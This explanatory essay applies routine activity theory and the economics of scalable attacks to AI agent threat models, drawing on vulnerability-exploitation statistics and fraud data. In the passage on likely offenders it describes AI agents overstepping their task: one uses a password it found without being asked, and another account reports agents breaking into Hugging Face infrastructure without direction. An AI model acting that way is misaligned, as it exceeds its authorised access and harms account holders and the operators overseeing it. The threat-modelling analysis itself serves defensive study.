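# Why technically feasible harms stay rare, and what that implies for AI agent threat models

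## The question and the three conditions for a crime

Many harms that almost anyone could commit are rare. Anyone with a door key could scratch every parked car they walk past. The act takes no skill, costs nothing and would seldom lead to an arrest, yet most cars parked on the street go years without being scratched this way. Law and decency explain part of this, but not why vandals pick one street and leave the next alone, or why break-ins across a country can rise for a decade while laws and people's morals stay much the same.

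The same gap between what people could do and what they do matters for artificial intelligence. Researchers regularly show that an AI system can write a convincing fraudulent email, find a flaw in a program or get round a restriction. Each demonstration establishes that a harm is possible, but how often it will happen depends on who would commit it, whom they could reach, and who or what stands in the way. Criminologists have studied these factors for almost fifty years, largely under the heading of routine activity theory, and their work is a reasonable place to start on the AI case. But if a harm has stayed rare because committing it was tedious, and AI takes over the tedious part, the old rate is a poor guide to the new one.

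### Why crime rose while America grew richer

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in their 1979 article *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*. They wanted to explain why American crime rose through most of the 1960s, when the country was prospering, and why the rise slowed in the 1970s, when it had a recession and growing unemployment. Theories that trace crime to hardship would predict roughly the reverse.

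Cohen and Felson looked for the answer in how people spent their days. Over the 1960s the employment rate of married women rose by about 31%, and women at college more than doubled as a share of the population. More people lived alone. Homes that once had somebody in them all day now stood empty, and people spent more of their time among strangers. To test the idea, the two built a yearly index for the United States from 1947 to 1974:

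$$\text{household activity ratio} = \frac{\text{working wives} + \text{households without a married couple}}{\text{all households}}$$

"Working wives" here means married women who lived with their husbands and were in the labour force. The ratio roughly estimates the share of households whose members were often out, and it rose with the official rates of burglary, robbery, assault, rape and homicide.

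The goods in the empty homes had changed too. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a British Home Office paper, report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale that year. Transistors and plastics had filled houses with valuable things that one person could carry. But many other things rose or fell steadily in those decades, so the correlation can't show that lighter televisions caused the rise in burglary. The household ratio has the same weakness. The account is persuasive because the pieces fit a mechanism that can be checked in other ways. For instance, burglars do take light goods more often than heavy ones, except for heavy goods with wheels.

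The theory leaves out the criminal's character almost entirely. Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given. They did not deny that poverty or upbringing could incline people to crime, but they argued that such explanations had failed to account for the trends, and that crime can rise with no change in anyone's inclinations because the same offenders come across more unguarded things. Felson and Clarke add the practical reason that a shopkeeper or a police force can change a shop's layout this month but can do very little about somebody's childhood.

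Some old experiments support the assumption that willing offenders are always in good supply. In the 1920s American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about the cheating and pocket coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time. In other experiments researchers left stamped, addressed letters in the street, and passers-by were less likely to post the ones that contained money. Felson and Clarke take these results to show that opportunity causes crime. That seems right for petty dishonesty, but burglary is much more serious than pocketing a coin, and the assumption probably becomes less accurate as the harm gets worse.

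### Offenders, targets and the people in the way

Cohen and Felson's theory began with predatory crime, in which an offender attacks a person or takes or damages property. Such a crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target, and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. If any one of these three conditions is missing, the crime does not occur.

A *likely offender* is a person or system that would commit the harm if the opportunity arose. Much of the literature uses "motivated offender", but *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) points out that Felson kept to "likely" because the theory deliberately sets motives aside. The word matters more now than it did in 1979, because we can ask how likely software is to do something without first deciding whether it has motives.

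A *suitable target* is a person, object or system worth attacking and within the offender's reach. Felson and Clarke prefer "target" to "victim" because the victim is often somewhere else: the burglar takes the television while its owner is at work. They list four properties that put a target at risk, all of them judged from the offender's side, with the acronym VIVA:

- *Value* is whatever the offender wants the thing for. Thieves take the latest hit from a record shop and leave the Beethoven at the same price.
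- *Inertia* is the weight that makes a thing hard to move.
- *Visibility* is exposure to the offender, as with cash that somebody flashes in public.
- *Access* covers the street layout, the open door and anything else that makes the target easy to get to.

A *capable guardian* is anyone or anything that protects a target and can interrupt an attack. Felson and Clarke use a broader definition, in which a guardian is anybody whose presence would discourage the crime. This is usually a neighbour or co-worker, seldom a police officer, and often someone who doesn't know they are guarding anything. Later work, which Lemieux and Abouzeid follow, makes guardianship depend on capability. The stricter definition is better for computers, because a protection can be switched on and visible to everyone but still be useless.

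Two more roles were later added to that of the guardian, who looks after the target. Felson's 1995 chapter *Those Who Discourage Crime* recounts that he added the handler in 1986, and that John Eck added the place manager in a 1994 study of illegal drug markets and joined all the roles into one scheme. A *handler* is someone or something with influence over the offender. Felson's original example was the parent, whose bond with a child gives the parent a "handle" on the child's behaviour. The handle works only if somebody who knows the child is nearby, so Felson argues that big cities and cars weakened this kind of control by letting teenagers misbehave where nobody knew their names. A *place manager* controls the setting, as a landlord, a doorman or a bus driver does.

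Felson also ranked all of these people by how responsible they are for the job. Owners, friends and relatives are the most responsible, followed by employees specifically assigned to it, then other employees, and finally bystanders. A clerk in charge of the jewellery cabinet is more likely to step in than a back-office accountant who passes it on the way to lunch, and the accountant is more likely to step in than a customer. Felson cites Pat Mayhew's finding that when too many people are nearby, each leaves the matter to the others and nobody acts.

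The roles also apply to computer crime, such as the theft of a password. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) sketches a similar case with stored credit card details, though only for the original three conditions. Suppose a thief copies an online shop's customer list, and one customer on it uses her shop password for her email too.

The likely offender is anyone who has the list and would use the customer's password if they noticed it. That may be the thief or someone who got the list from the thief. The target is her email account, so she doesn't have to be present. The account has value because of what it contains and what else it opens. It has almost no inertia, since the password can be copied while she keeps the original. Its visibility is low because it is one line in a very long list, and access depends on whether the password still works.

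Her guardians could include a second check at login, the email company's software for blocking suspicious logins, and the customer herself, if a warning reaches her in time. A warning she reads the next morning is present but comes too late to be a capable guardian. A handler would be a parent, partner or employer who knows the offender, notices what they are doing and has some influence over them. The email company is the place manager because it runs the login page, and it is also a guardian. Such overlaps are normal, and Felson put the police in six of the twelve boxes in his chart.

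### Three claims that people run together

These roles make it easier to separate three claims about the stolen password. The first is about possibility: a person holding it could get into the account. The second is about inclination: somebody holding it would do so, given the chance. The third is about rate: intruders get into some number of accounts per thousand in a year. Each claim requires its own kind of evidence. A single successful test shows that a break-in is possible. Evidence of inclination comes from observing how people (or systems) behave when they have the opportunity, as in the lost-letter experiments. Measuring a rate requires counting both the events and the accounts that were exposed.

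People most often go wrong by inferring how often a harm will happen from the fact that it can happen. A test in which the password works doesn't show whether anyone will bother with this customer, whether the second login check will stop them, or whether they could make money from a stranger's inbox. The reverse mistake, which is less common but may be more serious, is to infer from a low rate that a harm is hard to commit or that nobody wants to commit it. A single guardian, or the dullness of the work, may be keeping the rate low, in which case it will stay low only as long as that one factor remains.

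Sutton (2018), in *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme masquerades as a theory of crime*, argues that routine activity theory's three conditions are a truism, because nobody can say that a guardian was incapable or a target suitable until the crime has succeeded. The theory therefore explains each crime by restating that it happened. He adds that it cannot account for failed attempts. A burglar whom a neighbour chases off has still committed a crime, even though a capable guardian was there.

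Sutton is right about much loose usage, but his conclusion goes too far, because researchers can judge the conditions before a crime occurs. Cohen and Felson's household ratio came from figures on employment and marriage, which exist whether or not anyone breaks in. Researchers should describe targets and guardians beforehand, in terms that could turn out wrong. To account for failed attempts, they should count attempts and successes separately, since guardians may greatly reduce successes while doing little to reduce attempts.

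A *threat model* needs that discipline. It states who could cause which harm, to whom, by what route and past which protections. A demonstration supplies the route, but the rest has to come from elsewhere. It is especially easy to be wrong about who could cause the harm when it involves an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a code runner.

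If a person tells an agent to break into accounts with stolen passwords, the person is the likely offender and the agent is a tool, however capable it is. But suppose a person asks an agent to fetch an ordinary document, and the agent reaches a login page, finds somebody else's password and uses it without being asked to. The agent then has the offender's role, and the person who set the task is closer to a handler.

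Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that criminology has studied AI mainly as a tool of human offenders, and they collect cases from 2026 in which agents acted without human direction. In July, for example, agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. No human directed the attack, although humans had built the environment, granted the access and set the earlier tasks. Lemieux and Abouzeid call such agents "deviant" rather than "criminal" because "criminal" implies an intent they do not attribute to the systems.

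The rate of misuse depends on how many people want the harm and have an agent that will help. The rate of harm that nobody asked for depends on how many tasks agents run and the fraction in which an agent oversteps, so it could be high even if nobody had bad intentions.

### Whether the theory works online

Criminologists were early to apply Cohen and Felson's scheme to computers, though it is fair to doubt that it fits, since the two wrote about physical crimes such as burglary. *Environmental criminology and cybercrime* (2020) dates the use of such theories for cybercrime to after 2001, when Peter Grabosky described online offending as largely "old wine in new bottles" and warned that the internet might change opportunities and the capacity of guardians without changing criminal motives.

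The best-known objection came from Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*. Routine activity theory explains crime by people and things coming together at the same time and place. This is informative offline, because distance and daily schedules keep most offenders away from most targets most of the time. Yar describes the internet as an environment in which potential predators have everyone within instant reach, one person can affect thousands at once, and people can take on new identities at will. If every offender can always reach every target, proximity cannot explain why an intruder chose one account over another. Anonymity also weakens handlers, for much the same reason Felson gave for big cities. Yar still thought that the theory's core concepts carry over to a significant degree, but that the framework as a whole needs changes before it is applied to the internet.

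Time still matters online, which answers part of the objection. David Maimon and colleagues examined attacks on a large university's computers in 2013 and found that they increased during office hours, when more people were using the network. The role of place is harder to defend. Treating a website or network as the place and its operator as the manager works well enough for deciding who ought to act, but it does not restore the friction of distance, which the original theory relied on for much of its explanation.

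Eleven years after the objection, Yar helped to test it. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, tested whether the theory's elements predicted who in a sample of 9,161 people had fallen victim to six kinds of cybercrime. Visibility clearly did. The effects of accessibility and personal guardianship, roughly the user's own knowledge and care, varied from one crime to another. Value and technical guardianship, such as protective software, had almost no effect, though most people would have expected both to matter. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that this study "partly vindicated" the theory's move online, which is generous given that only visibility was a clear predictor.

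Other surveys also have mixed results. Reyns (2015), in *A routine activity perspective*, analysed a 2009 Canadian government survey and found that online exposure and target suitability were associated with more phishing, hacking and malware, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, people with more online protection also reported more victimisation. Ahmad and Thurasamy (2022) conducted a systematic review because findings of this kind kept disagreeing.

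The mixed survey results are probably less damaging to the guardian condition than they look. People may buy protection after an attack, and a survey that asks about both at once will then show a positive correlation between protection and victimisation. Mass messaging plausibly explains the weak effect of value too, since an offender who sends the same message to a million people has not picked any of them for their wealth. Guardianship may also matter at a stage of the crime that victim surveys do not clearly separate from the others. *Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves' Actions in Digital Environments*, an interview study that revisited the theory after those results, distinguishes the thief's selection of a target from the choices the thief makes during the attack. A good defence could stop the attack even if it had no effect on the selection.

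Surveys of individual users also can't detect the effect of a protection that every user has. In the password example, the strongest guardians are the email company's own checks, which cover every customer. Comparing customers would show no effect from these checks even if they stopped nearly every attack.

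## How rare feasible harms are, and how rarity is measured

Whether a harm counts as rare depends on the denominator. In 2023 the FBI counted 48 "active shooter" incidents in the United States, in which somebody sets out to kill people in a populated place, excluding gang violence and domestic disputes. That is almost one a week, but only one for every 7 million residents. Most residents have no gun, so a better measure of restraint includes only people who could readily carry out such an attack. About a third of American adults told the Pew Research Center that year that they owned a gun, which gives one incident for roughly every 1.75 million owners. If each owner spends a hundred days a year somewhere crowded, the rate per opportunity is about one in 175 million.

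$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{harmful events in a period}}{\text{opportunities, people exposed, or people able to do it, in the same period}}$$

All of these rates are correct, but they are useful to different people. A hospital planner needs the number per year or per resident. Someone studying likely offenders needs the rate per capable person. The rate per opportunity is closest to the puzzle of the door key and the parked cars, but it is the hardest to measure. Nobody records the times nothing happened, so the hundred days above are a guess.

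Product tampering is another harm that needs almost no skill. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago, killing seven people. People across the country learned from the news of a method that any customer could have copied. Over the next month the US Food and Drug Administration counted about 270 suspected tamperings and considered only 36 of them clear cases. The wave of imitation was small for a country of about 230 million people. Manufacturers then moved to sealed packaging, so the low rate since then isn't due to restraint alone.

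### Software flaws: many found, few attacked

Software offers much better numbers, because a public register, the CVE list, gives each reported security flaw its own identifier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, an American security company, counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A separate tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help.

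VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used against real systems, and it describes the exploited share as stable at about 1.4%. But the 2026 total is about twice the 2025 total, so at that share the number of exploited flaws would also roughly double, from about 670 of the 2025 flaws to about 1,400 of those in 2026.

The share of flaws that are exploited has fallen in recent years. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, divided the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in each half-year by the number published in it. The ratio fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its exploited list in 2025, according to Condon (2026), in *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, and Cornelißen gives 1,363 for 2026 up to mid-November. That is a rise of 54% with six weeks of the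 year left, while published flaws rose by 108%. The stricter list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also grew faster in 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025. Attackers are using more flaws than before, but that number has grown more slowly than the number of published flaws.

Exploitation may have accelerated during 2026, which complicates this. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June and concluded in July that the impact of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest". If VulnCheck compiled its November figure in the same way, it counted nearly 870 more in the next four and a half months, well over double the earlier monthly pace. Publication of flaws sped up by about as much, so the share exploited stayed near 1.4%. Late additions of old cases could explain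 part of the jump, but the July conclusion is still based on the slower part of the year.

Most published flaws may not be feasible to attack, so exploitation rates are more informative when measured against flaws with available attack code. Condon reports that VulnCheck found such code for more than 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025, yet attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by its end. About 420 flaws with 2025 numbers were on the exploited list, or about one for every 24 with code available. Much of the AI-generated code did not work, so the ratio for usable code is higher, but working attack code still seems to be a weak predictor of an attack.

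### Five shares for the same thing

Other organisations report quite different shares of flaws being exploited. *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*, from the security company Tenable, covers flaws disclosed over 21 months. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), from Luxembourg's national computer incident centre, combines several public lists. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) reports the highest share, using data from sensors that detect attack traffic at more than 100,000 organisations.

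| Source | Flaws in the denominator | With evidence of exploitation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable | 63,862 disclosed January 2024 to September 2025 | 314 | 0.5% |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 418,263 on the register in November 2026 | 3,690 | 0.9% |
| Condon | those numbered in 2025, followed to the year's end | about 420 | 1% |
| Garrity | those published January to June 2026 | 495, of any age | 1.4% |
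| Cyentia Institute | 237,687 published by May 2024 | 13,807 | 6% |

The highest share is twelve times the lowest, mostly because the organisations count different things. Sensors detect even failed attempts, whereas an entry on a curated list usually requires somebody to document an attack. Cyentia also looked at the whole history of each flaw, while Tenable looked only at recent ones. Still, in every count, at least 94% of known flaws have no recorded attack.

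The denominator is harder to defend than the numerator. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a program that writes new software modules, each with five new flaws, so that after $k$ rounds there are

$$T(k) = 11 + 5k$$

flaws, with no upper limit. Nobody would bother to attack them, so anyone who registered them all could push the exploited share as close to zero as they liked. The example is artificial, but AI-assisted searching may have a milder version of the same effect. If researchers register thousands of obscure flaws that no attacker would want, the share falls while attackers carry on exactly as before. Garrity found something like this in the early attacks: about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the register had grown enormously.

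Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software attacks, does not divide the two counts, because the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, which increases the number of published flaws without any change in the software. Its own rates cover each flaw's first 90 days and are separated by severity. Attackers go after about 270 in every 10,000 flaws rated critical and 92 in every 10,000 rated high. These rates are better because they track old and new flaws for the same length of time. Yet 61% of the flaws that came under attack were rated below critical, because there are many more of them.

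The flaws that AI finds don't look unusually dangerous so far. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. By November they had used two of the 442 credited to the AI company Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But these figures cover only flaws that researchers reported so that somebody could fix them, not flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves.

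### A few flaws carry most of the attacks

A flaw counts as "exploited" whether it was used in one intrusion or a million. In the Cyentia Institute data, half of the exploited flaws never reached more than 0.02% of the organisations with sensors, or about one in 4,600. Only 4.5% of the exploited flaws, about 620, reached more than a tenth of those organisations. These are the flaws an ordinary organisation is likely to encounter, and they make up about one in every 380 published.

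This concentration is an old finding. Allodi and Etalle (2017), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, cite a worldwide study that found fewer than twenty zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the software's maker can fix them. Two of these accounted for two million attacks, and the rest had volumes about five orders of magnitude lower. Criminal markets showed the same pattern. Exploit kits, ready-made attack packages for sale, drove millions of attacks. Each kit used at most ten flaws, later only three or four, and attackers kept using the same ones for almost two years. Allodi and Etalle conclude that threat models go wrong when they assume the attacker can choose freely among all known flaws.

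Allodi and Massacci (2018), in *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity*, compared the official register with 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in attacks. Most of the attacked flaws were easy to use. Attackers seldom used a difficult flaw, and when they did, it was one that would give them a great deal of control. Attackers also still target old flaws. GreyNoise (2026), which runs a worldwide network of sensors, recorded 7.3 million sessions in the second half of 2025 aimed at flaws from before 2015, four times the number for flaws from 2023 and 2024 together. A single flaw from 1999 accounted for most of the 7.3 million.

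The pattern is stable, but the flaws that make it up can change quickly. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review vulnerabilities old and new and something React2* reports that the most attacked flaw of 2025 rose to the top within the last three weeks of the year, so a ranking made at the end of November would have left it out.

These attacks also look much less rare to their targets. GreyNoise recorded 2.97 billion sessions in 162 days, or about 18 million a day. Not every session is an attack, but anyone running a machine exposed to the open internet should expect regular attempts against it, even though attackers ignore nearly all the flaws on the register.

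### Harms that are both feasible and common

The premise that feasible harms stay rare mostly fails for fraud. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which is based on a sample of residents' reports of their own experience, estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, or about one for every twelve adults. Spam is even more common. Kaspersky, a security company, classified 47% of the world's email in 2024 as spam.

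The period matters as much as the denominator here. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) starts from the observation that most internet users appear unharmed in any given year, and explains it by the need for mass attacks to pay on average. One fraud per twelve adults is consistent with that observation. But suppose that each adult faces an independent one-in-twelve chance every year. Then the chance of at least one fraud in ten years is

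$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{10} \approx 58\%.$$

The real figure is lower, since some people fall victim repeatedly, but fraud is still an ordinary risk of adult life. Few attempts succeed, because most fraudulent messages end up in a spam folder or go unanswered. Because one sender can reach millions of people, even a tiny success rate can produce many victims.

The premise that feasible harms stay rare is therefore too broad. Many are rare per capable person and per opportunity, but a minority are common per victim because each offender makes so many attempts. Anyone forecasting a new kind of harm has to establish which group it belongs to.

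### What the counts miss

Victims often don't report what happened to them. In England and Wales, fewer than one fraud in seven is reported to the police or the national reporting service, so official reports understate the number of frauds about sevenfold. Victims of computer intrusions may not even know that an intrusion happened.

Researchers partly get round this with honeypots, decoy machines that they connect to the internet and monitor. But honeypots attract only certain attacks. Those behind Zero Day Clock have recorded attacks on a quarter of the flaws listed as exploited. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple's products. The lists are also incomplete. Garrity reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against VulnCheck's honeypots, and only 12 of these were on CISA's list.

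Much of the counting is done by security companies, which sell protection against what they count. VulnCheck benefits commercially from listing many exploited flaws early, though it has also been one of the more vocal sceptics of AI-discovered ones. A more ordinary bias probably matters more: counts rise wherever people start looking. Garrity links much of the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began registering large numbers of flaws in WordPress plugins, which are small add-ons for websites. Trends that go back further are even less reliable. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticised the scoreboard for starting its series in 2018, when almost nobody kept track of exploited flaws. Some of the scoreboard's charts now start in 2021 for that reason.

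Dates can also be unreliable in the data people use to tell actual attacks from possible ones. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced the origins of 3,756 exploitation dates and found that 1,041 fell on days when somebody had added a batch of old cases to a list, so those dates don't show when the attacks began. In their first measurement, 40% of the dates were wrong because a data collector had recorded the publication of attack code, which shows only that an attack is possible, as an actual attack.

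Recent flaws have also had little time to be attacked. In the Cyentia Institute data, 40% of exploited flaws were first attacked within a month of publication and 70% within a year, but 7% were first attacked three years or more after publication. The shares for 2025 and 2026 will therefore rise, and comparing them now with the 6% for all earlier years makes the present look safer than it is.

The last difficulty, and perhaps the most serious for a threat model, is that event counts leave out severity. Many harms have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few events do most of the damage. One gunman in Lewiston, Maine, killed 18 of the 105 people who died in the 48 active shooter incidents the FBI counted in 2023. Investment fraud made up about 6% of the online crime complaints Americans filed with the FBI in 2024, but 40% of the $16.6 billion in losses.

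A short record will often contain none of the events that matter most. Take a harm with a 2% chance of happening each year and a cost of $5 billion when it does. Its expected cost is $100 million a year, as much as a steady stream of petty theft adding up to that sum. Yet the chance that ten years pass without a single case is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. Conversely, if ten years have passed without one, the highest yearly probability $p$ that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% level solves

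$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 26\%$. Ten quiet years cannot rule out a harm that happens, on average, every four.

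## Why many feasible attacks do not pay

Most people are careless online. They reuse passwords and put off updates, and in most years nobody robs them. Yet fraud is common. A series of papers that Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio published between 2010 and 2014 helps explain both facts. An offender who wants money from millions of strangers has to make a profit on average, counting the failed attempts. A few kinds of attack do, and they become very common, while many others would work against a particular person but lose money when used against a crowd.

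### Profit on average

Hardly anyone online can have a persistent attacker of their own, as Herley (2014) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. About two billion people were online when he wrote, so even two million criminals would have been outnumbered a thousand to one. Textbook threat models nevertheless often assume an attacker who tries every available method on one victim until something works, which makes any gap in the defences fatal.

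*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of careless bank customers who can be robbed by anyone who knows their dog's name. They are safe from this attack because a thief doesn't know in advance who they are, and there are so few of them that learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the vulnerable accounts are worth.

Herley writes the constraint as

$$E\{G\} - C > 0,$$

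where $E\{G\}$ is the average gain over all attacks, including those that fail, and $C$ is the average cost. The cost includes finding the victims and turning access into money. It is the price of all the *friction* in the offender's way, meaning any effort, delay, expense or exposure, whether or not anyone intended it as protection. People often treat $C$ as zero online. Herley replies that if attacks really cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and the puzzle about spam would be why there is so little of it.

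Costs grow in two different ways as an attacker reaches more people. In a *scalable attack*, the total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked:

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N).$$

Mass phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, are scalable, and so are viruses that spread by themselves. A non-scalable attack needs separate work for each target, so its total cost is proportional to the number of targets, $N$. Any attack that requires research into the victim, physical closeness or a long conversation is non-scalable. Herley thinks most types of attack are non-scalable, although most attacks people see are scalable. Reaching millions of people also has a drawback for the criminal, because defenders and rival criminals soon notice.

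A criminal who attacks one person at a time reaches far fewer people than one who attacks many at once, so each target has to be worth more. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) adds that the value must also be visible from outside and concentrated among a few people, as wealth and fame often are. This reasoning implies that a person of ordinary means is not worth the time it takes to research them individually.

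### When it pays to attack everyone

Suppose there are $N$ people and a share $d$ of them are *viable targets*, who would yield a net gain if attacked. Each viable person brings in $G$, and each attempt on anybody else loses $C$. An attacker who tries everyone can expect a profit of

$$N\,[\,dG - (1-d)\,C\,].$$

This is positive when $dG > (1-d)C$. Moving the terms in $d$ to one side gives $d(G+C) > C$, so attacking everyone pays only if

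$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}.$$

If 1% of people are viable targets, an attack pays only if a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Sending one more spam message costs almost nothing, so spam can pay even if hardly anyone responds. The attacker must also be able to get the money out, so being rich does not by itself make someone viable. Herley (2012) remarks in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is not a sure path to wealth.

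When the condition fails, the attacker has to choose. Viability isn't visible, but there are signs of it, such as where someone lives or whether they have fallen for a similar scam before. Herley treats the choice as a classification problem, like screening patients for a disease. The attacker combines the signs into a score for each person and attacks everyone above some threshold. Let $t$ be the share of viable people above the threshold and $f$ the share of non-viable people above it. The expected profit is then

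$$N\,[\,d\,t\,G - (1-d)\,f\,C\,].$$

Lowering the threshold slightly adds some viable people, worth $d\,\Delta t\,G$ per head of population, and some wasted attempts, which cost $(1-d)\,\Delta f\,C$. The attacker should keep lowering it until the two are equal, which happens where

$$\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta f} = \frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{C}{G}.$$

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots $t$ against $f$. A high slope means a strict threshold, so the attacker targets only people who look almost certain to be viable. The slope rises when viable people become rarer and when failures become more expensive relative to successes.

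In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Herley answers that the ridiculous story saves scammers work. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but every reply starts a long correspondence that somebody has to conduct by hand. A story about Nigerian millions puts off people who would otherwise waste the scammer's time before seeing through it. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. But Herley infers the strategy from the wording, and scammers who copied each other's old emails would produce the same pattern. Automation could help distinguish the two explanations. If software takes over the correspondence, wasted replies will take up little of the scammer's time, and Herley's account predicts that the stories should become more believable.

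### A worked example

If 1,000 of a million people are viable, $d = 0.001$. Each viable person brings in $100 and each failed attempt costs $10, so $G/C = 10$. Attacking everyone would pay only if more than one person in eleven were viable. With one in a thousand viable, it would lose about $9.9 million.

Suppose the attacker scores people before attacking, and the scores of viable and non-viable people follow separate bell curves (normal distributions), each with a standard deviation of 1. Non-viable people average 0 and viable people average 1.81. A randomly chosen viable person then outscores a randomly chosen non-viable person 90% of the time, which can serve as the attacker's ranking accuracy. A caption in Herley's paper gives the separation as 1.18, evidently with two digits swapped, since 1.18 would give an accuracy of only 80%.

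The best slope is $999 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 99.9$. For two such curves with separation $\mu$, the slope at a score $x$ is $e^{\mu x - \mu^2/2}$, so the threshold is

$$x^* = \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{\ln 99.9}{\mu} \approx 0.91 + 2.54 = 3.45.$$

About 5.1% of the viable people score higher than this score, close to Herley's figure of 5.18% for a slope of 100. About 0.028% of the others do too. The attacker therefore approaches about 330 people, of whom 51 are viable, and makes about $2,300. Nobody approaches the remaining 949 or so viable people, who would have paid if someone had.

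The same calculation with other costs and another ranking accuracy, always with $100 from each viable person, gives:

| Cost of a failed attempt | Ranking accuracy | People approached | Viable people found | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90% | about 330 | 51 | $2,300 |
| $1 | 90% | about 15,100 | 358 | $21,000 |
| $0.10 | 90% | about 183,000 | 818 | $64,000 |
| $10 | 99% | about 1,760 | about 600 | $48,000 |

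Cutting the cost of an attempt tenfold multiplies the number of attempts by about 46 but the number of victims by only seven. A second tenfold cut brings attempts to roughly 550 times the original number and victims to 16 times. The attacker finds the easiest victims first, and each further one takes more failed attempts. So if attempts rise steeply after attacks become cheaper, the number of victims has probably risen much less, though a sixteenfold increase is still very large. At ten cents an attempt, the attacker could target everyone and still make a small profit, $100 on a million attempts.

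An attacker with 99% ranking accuracy finds about 600 viable people at the original cost. A tenfold price cut finds only 358 and takes far more approaches, though a hundredfold cut still finds more people than the better ranking does. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy is a big improvement, since it means misranking one pair in a hundred instead of one in ten, but 95% accuracy would already find about 206 people, four times the original number.

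That kind of accuracy is hard to get. Herley points out that an attacker may need hundreds of past victims as examples to learn to recognise viable people, but where viable people are rare, the attacker can't find that many without already being able to recognise them. As viable people become rarer, the share of the population successfully attacked also falls faster than the share who are viable. With a ranking accuracy of 90% and $G/C = 100$, an attacker facing 200 million people, of whom one in 100,000 is viable, would find about four of the 2,000 viable people. If viable people were ten times rarer, the share of the population successfully attacked would fall about a thousandfold.

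Variety among targets has a similar effect. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker's best strategy reaches 34% of viable targets when a single attack works on all of them. If the same people fall into 20 groups that each need a different attack, it reaches about 2%. Each group is too small to justify much effort, even though no individual is harder to attack.

Attackers can also run out of money before an attack pays off. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, earning slightly more than $20,000. The attack makes a small profit on average, but an attacker who starts with $10,000 can afford only 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of spending it all without a success. At $2 an attempt, the same budget pays for 5,000 attempts, and the chance of no success drops below 1%. Cheaper attempts therefore help small operators in particular, who previously could not afford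 a long run of failures.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Nobody has measured the two bell curves, and the counts at the strictest thresholds depend on the curves' far tails, where a slightly different shape would change the results a lot. The model also assumes that the attacker has no competitors and knows the odds exactly. Real attackers compete with each other and have to guess the odds, so their returns are lower than the model predicts.

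### Getting the money out

*Monetisation* means turning access to an account, machine or file into money the offender can keep. The need to do this limits attacks separately from the cost of getting in. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from Regulation E, a US rule that limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports the theft promptly can lose at most $50, and many banks refund everything.

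If a password were enough to make a transfer that nobody could trace or reverse, any customer could double her money by moving her savings to another account of her own, reporting a theft and collecting the refund. Banks could not survive that, so Florêncio and Herley infer that they must be able to reverse almost any transfer that needs only a password, including one made by a thief.

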